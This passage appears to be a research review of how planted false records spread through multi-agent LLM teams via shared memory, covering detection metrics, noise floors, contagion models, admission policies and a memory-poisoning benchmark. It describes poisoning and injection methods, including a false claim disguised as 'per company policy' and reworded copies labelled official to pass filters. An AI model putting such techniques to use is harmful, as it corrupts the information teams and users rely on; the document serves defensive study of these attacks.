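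In their example, the false claim is that a program requires pandas-v2, a version of a data-analysis library. An agent adopts the claim by direct entailment if it writes "the dependency is pandas-v2", and by implicit reliance if it chooses its next action because of the claim but never mentions the version.

A search for matching words or numbers is a poor substitute for this definition. In the supplier task, an agent that has read "21 days" might write any of these sentences:

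| Sentence | Contains "21"? | Adopts the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| "Delivery takes 21 days." | Yes | Yes, by entailment |
| "The goods arrive three weeks after the order." | No | Yes, by entailment |
| "This supplier can't meet the two-week deadline." | No | Yes, by reliance |
| "The table gives 21 days, but the offer gives 12." | Yes | No |

Searching for "21" classifies only the first sentence correctly. Xie and colleagues tested a measure of word overlap on statements taken mainly from agent logs, with human-checked labels. It labeled 11.5% of the statements correctly, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 71.2% and 82.7% for two smaller models that detect entailment. All four percentages match whole-number counts out of 52, so the test set was probably small, but the gap between word overlap and the other methods is very large.

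More careful number matching can also fail. The program that Adeniji and colleagues used split "200-142-16" into 200, −142 and −16, so it missed that an agent had reused a wrong 142. For one model, the program's first version could not classify 56 of 155 cases because it found neither the wrong value nor the correct one later in the run. Once it could recognise values inside larger calculations and in running text, only 6 cases from the same runs remained undecided. Changing the detector alone can therefore change the reported result. Undecided cases should be labelled separately, since counting them as harmless would make the agent team look more robust than the evidence supports.

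An agent that doesn't object to an error has not necessarily adopted it. In one of the arithmetic runs, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and Claude Opus 4.8 simply continued with 6. In 260 of the 460 decided cases in the larger arithmetic test, this model replaced the wrong value without repeating the calculation or commenting on the error. These counts are approximate because the detector identified comments by searching for set phrases.

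Xie and colleagues applied only part of their definition when they counted. To fit a model of contagion, they planted a random codeword and counted only exact copies. For their experiments on agent frameworks, they searched for a marker and discarded mentions in which an agent rejected it. Such counts can miss paraphrases and cases where an agent relied on the record without mentioning it. A codeword also has no meaning for the task, so an agent that repeats it has not necessarily accepted anything.

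Implicit reliance is hard to establish by reading alone, because it depends on what the agent would have written with different input. The most direct test is to repeat the agent's step. For the supplier run, a researcher could take the analyst's complete input at step 6, make a copy with 21 changed to 12, and run the step several times on each version. If the cost figure changes with the delivery time, the analyst relied on the delivery time. This test takes much less computation than repeating the whole run.

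Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no label also fails to capture partial adoption. For example, an analyst who writes "12 to 21 days" has neither rejected the planted record nor fully accepted it.

### How far to trust a judge

Large experiments produce too many outputs for people to read, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Yu and colleagues did this in their work on error propagation, which compares disturbed and undisturbed runs. They audited their judge on 200 pairs of outputs from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The judge scored how much the severity of an error changed between the two outputs in each pair. They compared its scores with the average of those from GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, each used with two prompts.

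They measured agreement with Lin's concordance coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and lower when they differ in pattern or overall level. The cheaper candidate judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, reached 0.87 for factual errors but only 0.60 for hallucination (invented content). Part of the gap comes from the reference, since GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with each other at 0.93 on factual errors and 0.75 on hallucination. Their judgements of source faithfulness were less consistent than those of factual errors or hallucination, and source faithfulness is arguably the category closest to whether an agent relied on a particular record.

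The audit compares models with each other, so it can't reveal a mistake they all make. It also concerns changes in severity on a scale, and a judge that does well at this may do less well at deciding whether an agent adopted a claim.

Human labels can be unreliable too. Adeniji and colleagues asked two people, who couldn't see the automatic labels, to judge whether the agent had really verified a result in each of 40 runs. Their agreement was 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. By contrast, the automatic check of the final answer matched the human labels in every run.

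This suggests asking a judge narrow, factual questions such as "What delivery time does this text assume?" rather than "Did the agent rely on the wrong record?", which leaves much more to interpretation. The answer to the first question is 12, 21, some other number or "cannot tell", and a program can compare it with the log.

### Comparing with a control run

Comparing whole runs can detect effects that the log or text of a single run would not reveal, such as a check that an agent skipped. Mazhar and colleagues made 614 such comparisons on 32 GAIA tasks with attached files, using three models. They paired each clean run with one in which they corrupted information that the agents had extracted from a file, for instance by swapping table columns or changing numbers. They kept the agents' roles, prompts, tools, workspace layout, stopping rules and random seeds the same in both runs.

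Agents phrase things differently in every run, so comparing the full text would make almost everything look affected. Mazhar and colleagues reduced each event to a signature that records, for example, which agent the coordinator chose, or which tool an agent called and whether the call succeeded. They then counted the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of signatures into the other, and divided that number by the length of the longer sequence.

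For example, the agents in a short control run might act in the order planner, researcher, analyst, writer, checker. In the faulted run, the order might be planner, researcher, analyst, checker, analyst, writer, checker. Two insertions turn the first sequence into the second, which has seven events, so the distance is 2/7, or about 0.29. The runs first diverge at the fourth event.

Mazhar and colleagues sorted the pairs by whether the structure and the outcome had changed:

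| | Same outcome as the clean run | Different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Similar structure | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| Different structure | 40.3% | 39.9% |

In the largest group, the agents reached the same outcome through different steps. With one corrupted spreadsheet, they needed nine steps instead of three. Mazhar and colleagues call this recovery, but their definition requires only that the outcome match the clean run's, so two matching wrong answers would also qualify.

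The 15.3% of pairs with a similar structure and a different outcome matter most for planted records. In one of these pairs, a watermark on an image led to a shorter list of fractions, although the same agents acted in the same order. The same could easily happen in the supplier run, where the analyst writes one cost figure whether the delivery time is 12 days or 21, so the signature would be the same. A study of planted records therefore has to compare the values in the entries as well as the sequence of events.

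A study of shared memory should also compare all runs with a planted record against all control runs, whether or not an agent read the record. Adeniji and colleagues found that comparing runs in which an agent met a fault with runs in which none did can be badly misleading. In their experiment, each tool call had its own chance of a fault, so an agent that struggled and made more calls also met more faults. For a model that often repeated itself, runs with a fault were about 26 percentage points less accurate than runs without one. When they instead compared runs by whether the first call was faulty, which depended only on chance, the gap was 8.4 points.

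### Subtracting the noise floor

Comparing each faulted run with one control run shows that they differ, but not how much they would have differed without the planted record. The researcher must also compare control runs with each other to measure how much they differ, which is called the noise floor.

Mazhar and colleagues measured how much runs differ without a fault by repeating clean runs five times on 20 tasks. The median distance between runs was 0 and the mean was 0.05, but the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the distances, was 0.1173. Since the median is 0 and distances can't be negative, about a quarter of the clean pairs must have differed by roughly 0.12 or more. So some of the 80.2% of faulted runs with a changed structure would probably have changed without the fault, and the published shares are not corrected for this.

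Outcomes also have a noise floor. When Adeniji and colleagues repeated questions under identical conditions at temperature 0, one model switched between right and wrong answers on 1.0% of the questions and another on 7.9%.

Suppose 15% of steps differ between two control runs of the supplier task, and 40% differ between a control run and a faulted run. Subtracting the first figure from the second attributes 25 percentage points to the planted record, but this relies on several assumptions.

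Subtracting the 15% of steps that differ by chance from the 40% that differ in total assumes that chance and the fault never change the same step. Some steps that the record affected would have differed anyway, and the subtraction leaves them out. If chance and the fault act independently, the share f of steps affected by the fault follows from 1 − (1 − 0.15)(1 − f) = 0.40, which gives about 29%. If they are not independent, f could be anywhere between 25% and 40%.

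The subtraction also assumes that chance has the same effect in both kinds of run. A fault that sends the agents on a long detour gives them more opportunities to diverge at random, and some of the 25 points may come from that. The result also depends on how the researcher lines up the steps. If the faulted run has one extra step near the start and the researcher matches steps by number, nearly every later step will look different.

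Even a correct figure of 25 points doesn't identify the affected steps. If 40 of 100 steps differ, about 15 would be expected to differ without the fault, and the comparison can't show which. The logs help because a step that differs but used no tainted data probably differs by chance, unless the record influenced it by a route the log doesn't cover. The researcher can also save the team's state just before step 3 and continue from there several times with each value, so that the runs don't differ before that step.

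A test of llmmas-otel shows why the noise floor matters. The experimenters delayed a single model call by one second in ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, and ran 30 tasks five times per condition. The delayed runs took longer by a mean of 48.1 seconds and a median of 13.9. The experimenters interpret this as a small delay cascading through later interactions. But the delay does not change the text that the agents read, and the experimenters do not report how much fault-free runs differ from each other, so ordinary variation in run length may account for much of the difference.

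The number of runs a study needs depends on the size of the effect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between passes, detecting a 2-point change in the success rate takes about 9 passes per agent, and a 1-point change takes 36. Each pass covers 500 tasks, so nine repetitions of the supplier task alone would be far less precise. Counting every step as a separate observation doesn't solve this, because one early difference can change all the steps that follow.

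## Counting the agents, reads and answers a wrong record reaches

Once a researcher has worked out which steps the planted record affected, they still have to choose what to count. Studies of shared memory differ in whether they count agents, reads of the store, wrong entries or wrong results, and these counts can give very different impressions of the same run.

### The supplier run in numbers

Let F be the set of wrong records in the shared state. In the supplier run, F consists of the planted row, the analyst's cost figure and the writer's draft. For the table, we assume the analyst and the writer each declare which records they used.

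| Measure | How to calculate it | Supplier run |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Agents that read a record in F, out of all agents | 4 of 5 |
| Adoption | Agents that asserted a wrong record or relied on one, out of all agents | 2 of 5 |
| Exposed reads | Reads of the store while it held a wrong record | 4 before the correction |
| Share of steps affected | Steps after the edit that produced something wrong because of the record, out of all steps after the edit | 3 of 11 |
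| Derived wrong records | Records in F other than the planted one | 2 |
| Amplification | Entries whose author names a record in F as a basis, divided by the size of F | 2/3, or about 0.67 |
| Share of outputs wrong | Wrong final products, out of all final products | 1 of 2 |

Reach is the size of a union:

`reach = |R(row) ∪ R(cost figure) ∪ R(draft)|`

Here R(x) is the set of agents that read record x, and the bars denote the number of agents in a set. The writer reads both the row and the cost figure, but the union counts it only once. Adding up the readers of each record would give five, the same count as if the error had also reached the planner.

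The share of steps affected depends on what "affected" means. Three of the 11 steps (6, 7 and 12) produced something wrong. The checker's objection at step 9 and its correction at step 10 are right, but neither would have happened without the planted record. Comparison with an otherwise identical control run would therefore show 5 changed steps, while the taint rule marks 7.

A researcher counting exposed reads has to decide whether derived records count. Agents read the wrong row at steps 4, 6, 7 and 9. The wrong cost figure is still in the store when the planner reads the corrected row, so a strict count includes that read too, even though the planner never reads the cost figure.

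Amplification can rise just as the team begins to recover. If the checker names the wrong row as the basis for its correction, the value goes from 0.67 to 1. Dividing the two derived records by the single planted one would give 2 instead.

The error reached 80% of the agents, but 27% of the steps went wrong, so a report could make the team look fragile or robust by giving only one of these correct figures. Which measure matters depends on the use. A customer who receives the report and the schedule cares about the outputs. A second team that will take over the table for its own task should care more about the two wrong records the first team left in it.

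The number of tokens a run uses is a poor substitute for any of these counts. In the experiments of Mazhar and colleagues, runs with a similar structure to the clean runs but a different outcome used about as many tokens as the clean runs. Runs that took a detour and reached the same outcome used a median of 1.5 times as many. Among the runs that used less than 1.2 times as many tokens as the clean run, 76.2% gave a wrong answer, so a monitor that flagged only runs with high token use would miss many failures.

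It also helps to count actions outside the system separately, because an agent can still correct a tainted entry before anyone uses it but can't stop a command that a device has already carried out. Zhan and colleagues ran a smart-home assistant with a corrupted device schedule. When a late alert arrived, the error had tainted 15 of 81 tasks, and the assistant had carried out 7 tainted lamp commands (both medians).

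### One name for different quantities

Studies can mean different things by "reach". *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines "dissemination reach" as the share of honest agents that accept a false claim in a given round. In its main experiments, one agent promoted the claim to five honest ones. After ten rounds, between 33.7% and 96.0% of the honest agents accepted it, depending on the model and on who could talk to whom. When the same models judged the claims alone, they accepted at most 9.1% of them.

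These are adoption rates. Every honest agent has the claim in its input in every round, so reach measured as exposure would be 100% from the start. The same formula would give 2 of 5 for the supplier run rather than 4 of 5.

"Amplification" has a second meaning too. Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026), in *HARP*, compare each disturbed run with a clean one and score how far every agent's output has moved. They then divide the total for all agents by the total for the agents the attack targeted:

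`harm amplification = deviation of all agents / deviation of the targeted agents`

In their system of seven financial agents, without any defence, the worst fault depends on the measure:

| Fault | Harm amplification | Attack success | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One corrupted specialist | 3.91 | 58.0% | 0.18 |
| Corrupted shared context | 1.64 | 70.7% | 0.33 |
| Delayed or persistent fault | 1.49 | 60.4% | 0.49 |

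Corrupted shared context had a low ratio even though it caused more total deviation across all agents than one corrupted specialist did, 1.20 against 0.87. The ratio was low because the targeted agents accounted for 0.76 of the deviation, compared with 0.22 for the lone specialist, which made the denominator larger. A study that reported only this ratio would understate the effect of faults in shared memory.

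### How the Correlated Promotion Benchmark works

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures exposure and adoption in the same runs. Its Correlated Promotion Benchmark (CPB) compares admission policies, the rules for deciding which claims may enter a team's shared memory. Deciding is difficult because an agent can read a record, rephrase it and propose it again, so that one source looks like two. Qi, Xu and Li (2026) had already argued in *When Not to Write Memory* that repeated claims are not independent evidence. They had also designed a test of the harm that wrongly admitted claims do later, but had not run it.

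One half of the benchmark, CPB-Static, consists of 1,200 prepared episodes built from public fact-checking and citation data. The right decision, set by a fixed rule, is to admit a claim if it is supported and has at least two independent sources, and otherwise to withhold it. On the 400 test episodes, two simple trained classifiers agreed with the rule about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the best hand-written policy. The classifiers had learned from episodes labelled by the same rule, so their lead is not surprising. CPB-Static only simulates how a claim spreads, using fixed values for reach and severity, so it can't show what a wrong record does to a working team.

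CPB-Live runs a real team of six agents for six rounds. In each round:

1. The agents receive any source documents assigned to them and read the shared store.
2. They propose claims of one sentence each, and list the documents and shared records each claim rests on.
3. The admission policy decides on each claim. It can promote the claim, ask for more evidence, keep the claim private or abstain.
4. Promoted claims enter the store, where every agent can read them from the next round on.

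The store logs every read and write. In round six, a separate model instance, the consumer, receives a question and the contents of the store. Its instructions are to use only the shared records and to reply "unknown" if they do not contain the answer.

In one scenario, an agent receives a document in round 2 stating that the Croften county board appointed Petra Kyle as its head. In the same round, another agent receives a document that names Maro Dain instead. In round 4, a register document confirms Kyle. Everything in the scenarios is invented, so no model can know the answer from its training.

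The false claim here starts in a source document, so an agent has to propose it and the policy has to accept it before it enters the store. In the supplier run, the experimenter edits the store directly.

Li and colleagues ran 100 configurations with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5. In each run, one model served as all six agents and the consumer. Sixty configurations were base scenarios, including ten that repeated others with the order of claims swapped. The other forty gave one agent two sources at once, to test how policies handle copies.

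### Exposed reads and harm

CPB counts exposed reads over the consumer's reads, C:

`exposed reads = |{r ∈ C : some b ∈ F has t_b < r}|`

Here t_b is the round in which false record b entered the store. A read counts if any false record was available at the time, whether or not that record concerned the question. None of the policies removes records, so every read counts once the first false record has entered the store.

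Li and colleagues call this quantity "propagation damage", though they describe it as a measure of exposure within the simulation. A wrong record does no harm if its reader ignores it, so similar exposure can lead to different rates of false answers. When the policy admitted everything, the Qwen and Gemma runs had almost the same number of exposed reads, 263 and 262, but the consumer gave a false answer in 45% of the Qwen runs and only 32% of the Gemma runs.

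The count of exposed reads also barely changes with the number of false records in the store. Llama's agents repeated themselves a great deal and wrote 735 false records, while Qwen's wrote 62, but Llama had 265 exposed reads and Qwen had 263. The totals are close because one false record is enough to make all later reads count as exposed, and in nearly every affected run the first one arrived in the first two rounds.

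Exposure is still worth measuring because it shows how many chances a wrong record had to do harm. A consumer that ignores the record when answering one question may use it for the next. Researchers can count exposure directly from the log once they have decided which records are false. But they should not call it "damage", and a study that reports exposed reads should also report wrong answers.

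The count depends on how records are judged to be false. An earlier scoring rule in the same project marked a claim as false if it cited a false document. Claude agents often mentioned such documents in hedged statements, and under this rule the Claude runs had 324 false claims and 275 exposed reads. The final method uses a language model to judge whether the sentence itself asserts the false proposition. Under this method, the same runs had 56 false claims and 214 exposed reads. In a blind check, a human annotator agreed with the model's judgment on 87% of 120 sentences.

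CPB's amplification measure was harder to use because it relies on what agents declare. Qwen's agents declared no shared record as a basis for any of their 78 claims in the base scenarios, so their measured amplification was zero regardless of which records they had used.

### What the consumer repeats

The consumer nearly always repeated a false record when the store held no true one. With exactly one false record visible and no competing truth, it asserted the false value in 97% to 99% of probes, depending on the model. The table pools all models and policies:

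| False records visible | True record also visible | Probes | Consumer asserted only the false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 553 | 98% |
| 1 | Yes | 160 | 15% |
| 2 | No | 22 | 95% |
| 2 | Yes | 8 | 0% |
| 3 or more | No | 57 | 89% |
| 3 or more | Yes | 24 | 42% |

The 98% is partly a result of the design. The consumer was told to use only the store, the facts were fictional, and it had no document to check, so a model that follows instructions should give the stored answer. The figure is therefore a fair estimate for an agent that has only the shared record, like the analyst in the supplier run, who never opens the supplier's offer. It is weak evidence about the checker, because the checker can compare the record with the offer.

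A competing true record made a large difference, but the fall from 98% to 15% overstates it, because the consumer named both values in another 46 of the 160 probes. Counting those, it gave the false value in 60% of the probes with Qwen, 43% with Gemma, 33% with Llama and 16% with Claude Opus 5. A user who asks "who heads the board?" and gets two names can at least see that something is wrong, but an automated step that takes the first name would not detect the conflict.

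All the probes with both kinds of record come from scenarios like the county board one, in which an official document later confirms the truth. A true record without that support might protect the consumer less. The rise to 42% with three or more false records is based on only 24 probes, and the rate was zero with two false records, so there is no clear trend.

### Keeping false claims out without losing true ones

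An admission policy could prevent every false answer by admitting nothing, but the consumer would then answer "unknown" to everything. A useful policy has to reject false claims and let true ones through. The main policies in CPB-Live work as follows:

- **Share all** admits every claim.
- **Majority vote** admits a claim if a cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it.
- **LLM judge** shows the claim, its sources and the current records to a language model, which decides.
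- **Independence vote** merges near-identical sources and then requires two that support the claim.
- **Source-type rule** (the "governance rule" in CPB) admits a claim if a recent source of an official type supports it and nothing contradicts it.

The next table gives the range across the four models. The first two columns are shares of the claims that each policy had to judge. False answers are a share of all runs, and correct answers are a share of the runs whose scenario contained a true value.

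| Policy | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | False answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share all | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| LLM judge | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
| Independence vote | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Source-type rule | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The independence vote rejected true claims more often than false ones. Many facts have only one source, and a rule that requires two will exclude them. In the supplier task, only the offer gives the delivery time, so this rule would reject the correct time of 12 days as well as the wrong one of 21 days.

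Admission rates alone can mislead. With Llama, the majority vote rejected 89% of false claims, but the agents kept proposing the same claims, and one admitted copy exposed the consumer as much as ten. Exposed reads therefore stayed at 98% of their level under share all, and the consumer gave false answers in 45% of runs, compared with 47% under share all. Repeated proposals can also help true claims reach the consumer. The source-type rule admitted only 13% of Llama's true claims, yet the consumer answered correctly in 65% of the runs that had a true answer.

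Only the source-type rule produced few false answers and a reasonable number of correct ones for every model, but the scenarios suited it. The consumer agent using this rule answered correctly in 90% of the cases where the scenario supplied an official document for the true claim, and in none of the mixed scenarios, where an agent has to combine a background fact with a later one.

Li and colleagues also tested parts of two published memory systems. Mem0, a memory layer that merges duplicate entries, merged 86% of the claims admitted from Llama's agents into existing records, and most of these merges combined a false claim with a false record. The consumer still gave false answers in 41% of the runs. A consistency check from A-MemGuard, a defence against poisoned memory, rejected between 0% and 18% of false claims. The check compares a claim with its cited sources, so a false claim can pass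 if the document it came from is also false.

### Rewording a copied source

A policy that looks for copies can fail if someone changes the wording. To test this, Li and colleagues gave an agent a false document and a copy of it in the same round. The copy was word for word, reworded, or reworded and labelled as an official register document. This table shows how often the consumer then asserted the false claim:

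| Policy | Word-for-word copy | Reworded copy | Reworded copy with official label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share all | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Majority vote | 88% | 85% | 78% |
| LLM judge | 63% | 67% | 73% |
| Independence vote | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| Source-type rule | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Independence vote with known copies | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The independence vote compares the wording of the texts, so it detected the word-for-word copy but counted the reworded one as a second source. The source-type rule does not check for copies. It rejected both versions when they came as ordinary web text but accepted the false claim when the copy had an official label.

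The last row is a diagnostic that no real policy could match, because the experimenters specified which documents were copies. It rejected all three, but it also admitted none of the true claims whose only second source was a copy. When a false claim had an independent second source, it admitted the claim 95% of the time, close to the 90% for true claims. A policy can use a perfect record of who copied whom to count independent sources, but not to determine whether they are right. Each percentage comes from at most 40 runs.

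The wording of the copies matters for the same reason in an experiment with a planted record. If a defence is meant to detect that the analyst's cost figure and the writer's draft both depend on one row, the test should include versions that paraphrase the row.

### Stopping the agents from reading the store

A wrong record can in principle reinforce itself when agents read and repeat it, because the repetitions make it look better supported. Li and colleagues tested how much this loop contributed by stopping the agents from reading the shared store, while the consumer could still read it and the policy admitted everything. They ran the 60 base configurations with and without agent reads, using two models.

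| | Claude, agents read | Claude, agents can't read | Qwen, agents read | Qwen, agents can't read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per run | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| False records written, all runs | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| Exposed reads | 115 | 122 | 147 | 147 |
| False answers | 27% | 23% | 30% | 25% |

About three quarters of what Claude's agents wrote disappeared, but the number of false records hardly changed. The counts of false answers differ by two or three runs out of 60. The false claims came from the source documents, and the agents would have written them into the store anyway.

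This doesn't show that reading shared records is harmless. Every claim was admitted at once, so a false claim did not need extra support. Repetition could matter more under a policy that counts supporters, but Li and colleagues did not test that combination. The supplier run also differs in that the false value exists only in the shared table. Cutting off access to the table would prevent the error from spreading, but it would also stop the analyst from doing its job.

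### One user's convention in another user's answer

A record can cause errors without being false. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a single agent that serves several users and keeps what it learns from each in a shared store. One user may introduce a convention that suits their own work, and the agent may then apply it to another user's work.

In one case, a user asks for the five most frequent lab tests and adds that microbiology cultures should count as lab tests for a clinical dashboard. The agent stores the question together with the code it wrote to answer it. A second user asks for the same list without mentioning cultures. The agent finds the stored example, reuses its code and returns the wrong list.

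The study covers three kinds of convention. A semantic convention changes what a term means, as with the lab tests. A transformation convention changes how the agent presents or processes a result, for example by reporting "nonzero" instead of a count. A procedural convention changes the method, for example by counting patients when the question is about procedures.

The researchers wrote 34 such conventions by hand and paired each with up to three later tasks from existing test sets. They kept only tasks the agent solved without the convention in its store, then ran each one three times with the convention present, using GPT-4o at temperature 0. Two of the datasets, MIMIC-III and eICU, contain hospital records, which the agent queries by writing code. In the third, the agent works in a simulated Slack workspace and sees the full history of earlier conversations.

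| Kind of convention | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 59% | 89% | 83% |
| Transformation | 69% | 67% | 20% |
| Procedural | 44% | 64% | 67% |
| All kinds | 60% | 71% | 57% |

The percentages are the share of later runs whose result changed because of the stored convention. Unlike CPB's consumer, the hospital agent could have worked out the answer from the database instead, but it still followed the stored example in most runs.

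Yang and colleagues chose conventions that would produce an error if the agent reused them, and made the later questions similar to the earlier ones, so these figures don't estimate how often users of such a system would get wrong answers. The hospital agent retrieved four of the five entries in its memory each time, so it was almost certain to see the convention. The study therefore holds exposure, in the sense used for the supplier run, close to 100% and measures how often it leads to a wrong output. A store with thousands of entries might expose far fewer users.

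Comparisons within the table also need care. Six of the nine figures for single types rest on only three conventions each, or at most 27 runs. For the hospital data, a program compared the answer with the correct one, whereas for Slack a language model judged whether the agent's behaviour reflected the convention.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each interaction before it entered the store, removing anything that applied only to the original user. The overall rate fell from 57% to 6% on Slack, from 71% to 33% on eICU and from 60% to 41% on MIMIC-III. Slack conversations are plain text, so rewriting the text removed most traces of the convention. In the hospital memory, the rewriter often cleaned the question but left the code unchanged. One stored solution computed the range of a patient's breathing rates because its user had wanted the size of a change without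 its sign. The rewriter removed this preference from the question, but the code still computed the range, so the next user received 26 instead of the difference between the last value and the first.

The failures also differed between the two hospital datasets. On eICU, almost every failure was a confident wrong answer. On MIMIC-III, whose database is more complicated, 41% of the failures produced no answer, often because the altered code did not run. A user can see a missing answer and ask again, so a count of wrong outputs should list such cases separately.

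## How the team's communication structure changes the spread

In the supplier run, one wrong row could mislead several agents because they could all read the table. If the agents had been arranged in a chain, with each reading only the output of the one before it, the wrong delivery time could have spread only down the chain. Researchers describe such arrangements as communication graphs, in which an arrow from one agent to another means that the second reads what the first writes. In a star, a central agent called the hub exchanges messages with all the others, which don't read one another's messages. In a mesh, every agent reads every other agent's messages.

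Two groups have used injection experiments to fit models that predict how far an error will spread through a team's communication graph. Xie and colleagues model the error as a contagion that passes between agents. Yu and colleagues measure how strongly each agent responds to a wrong input and combine these responses along the workflow.

### An error as a contagion

In the contagion model, an agent adopts a false claim when it asserts the claim or relies on it, as defined earlier. The probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t is s_i(t), and the average of this probability over all agents is the coverage, S(t). Two rates determine how it changes:

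- The transmission rate β is the probability that an agent who has adopted the claim passes it on to a given reader in one round.
- The recovery rate δ is the share of adoption lost in each round because agents forget the claim, correct themselves or check it.

`s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏_j (1 − β s_j(t))]`

The first term is the adoption that survives from the previous round, and the second is new adoption. The product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads, and gives the probability that none of them passes the claim on. If β is 0.1 and an agent reads two others that have both adopted the claim, its chance of adopting it in that round is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. This assumes that the two influence the agent independently, which is doubtful when both are repeating the same record.

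### When a small error grows

While few agents have adopted the claim, the equation simplifies to a fixed growth factor per round:

`growth factor = 1 − δ + β × ρ`

Here ρ is the spectral radius of the communication graph, which is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the matrix that records who reads whom. If every agent held some amount of a substance and in each round passed a full copy of that amount to each of its readers, the total would eventually grow by a factor of ρ per round. If every agent reads k others, ρ equals k.

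An error therefore grows at first if β × ρ exceeds δ. For six agents who all read one another, ρ is 5. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.3, the growth factor is 1 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2, so an average adoption probability of 1% rises to about 1.2% after one round and 1.44% after two. If the same six agents form a star, ρ is the square root of 5, about 2.24. With the same β and δ, the growth factor is 0.92 and the error dies out.

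Even when a claim spreads at first, some agents may not end up adopting it. With the values for the six-agent mesh, the full equation levels off at about 36% coverage, where recoveries balance new adoptions.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) also uses a spectral radius to indicate whether errors will multiply, but calculates it from each agent's estimated influence on every other agent.

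### Why the condition fails for a chain

In a one-way chain, the imaginary substance moves one place along in each round and eventually drops off the end, so the spectral radius is 0. The growth condition can never hold, however easily the agents pass errors on, because it tests whether an error can keep multiplying through loops. An error can still reach the last agent, since it only has to pass through each agent once. If each handover succeeds with a probability of 0.9, an error that starts with the first of six agents reaches the last in 59% of runs.

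The calibration runs of Xie and colleagues show the same problem. They used the random codeword described earlier, with five agents, five rounds and 20 runs per structure. The table shows their fitted rates, along with the spectral radius calculated from each graph:

| Structure | β | δ | Radius | β × radius | Growth predicted? | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 1.34 | Yes | 100% |
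| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 1.48 | Yes | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | No | 92% |

The codeword reached 92% of the chain's agents, although a developer who relied on the condition would have judged the chain safe. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk.

The full equation matched the observed curves closely, but a close match was easy to get with two adjustable rates and only four points per curve. The fitted β also varies from 0.37 to 0.92 between structures, although it is supposed to describe only the agents. This may be because several copies of the same codeword have less effect than independent attempts would. With β at 0.37, an agent that reads four adopters has an 84% chance of adopting the codeword in one round, close to the 92% for an agent in the chain with a single predecessor. Whatever the reason, a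 rate measured in one structure can't safely be used to predict the spread in another.

### Six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also tracked an error through teams built with six frameworks (software kits for assembling agents). They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the system instructions of the agent that acted first. In a separate experiment, they sent a false claim in an ordinary message, worded as a cooperative instruction with phrases such as "per company policy", and checked whether the claim appeared in the team's final product.

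| Framework | Structure | Final coverage, error in instructions | Final products infected, disguised message |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 89% | 85–97% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 100% | 98–100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 100% | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 100% | 32–52% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 100% | 95–100% |
| Camel | Mesh | 100% | 100% |

The ranges in the last column cover three sets of tasks. When the error was in the instructions, structure affected how fast the error spread much more than how far it finally spread. In the chains, coverage rose one agent at a time. In the stars, it jumped once the hub adopted the notice, and in the meshes nearly every agent had adopted it within three steps. Some teams included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the error.

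These rates should not be taken as estimates for a planted record, because agents normally follow their system instructions and a row in a table does not have that authority. When Xie and colleagues sent the false claim as a plain message without the disguise, it reached almost none of the final products, except for MetaGPT on one set of tasks, where it reached 47%. The wording therefore mattered far more than the structure. LangGraph and CrewAI are both stars, yet the disguised message infected all of LangGraph's products and at most about half of CrewAI's. Something other than the shape of the graph must explain the difference, such as how each hub selects and passes on what it reads.

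Xie and colleagues also kept most errors from spreading without changing the communication structure. They added a program that split each message into single claims, checked them and blocked those that failed. Depending on how strict the checks were, 89% to 94% of final products stayed free of the false claim, compared with 32% when the agents only reviewed their own work. When the program checked claims but didn't block any, the figure was 3%. In the contagion model, blocking lowers β without changing the graph.

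### Errors at the hub and late corrections

Where the error enters can matter even when the structure is fixed. In the two star frameworks, Xie and colleagues compared an error planted in the hub with one planted in a worker:

| Framework | Error in the hub | Error in a worker |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

A hub passes its mistakes to every worker, while a worker's mistake reaches the other workers only if the hub passes it on. But these figures probably also depend on how often the first agent adopted the planted error. The teams had four agents, so a worker that always adopted its own planted error would by itself bring the final coverage to 25%. The lower figures suggest that the worker often ignored the error or never had a turn, unless Xie and colleagues averaged over the whole run. An experiment on hubs should therefore report separately how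 often the first agent adopted the error and how often others adopted it from that agent.

A shared table resembles a hub because every agent can read it directly. But the table returns whatever is stored in it, while a hub agent may notice a mistake and refuse to pass it on.

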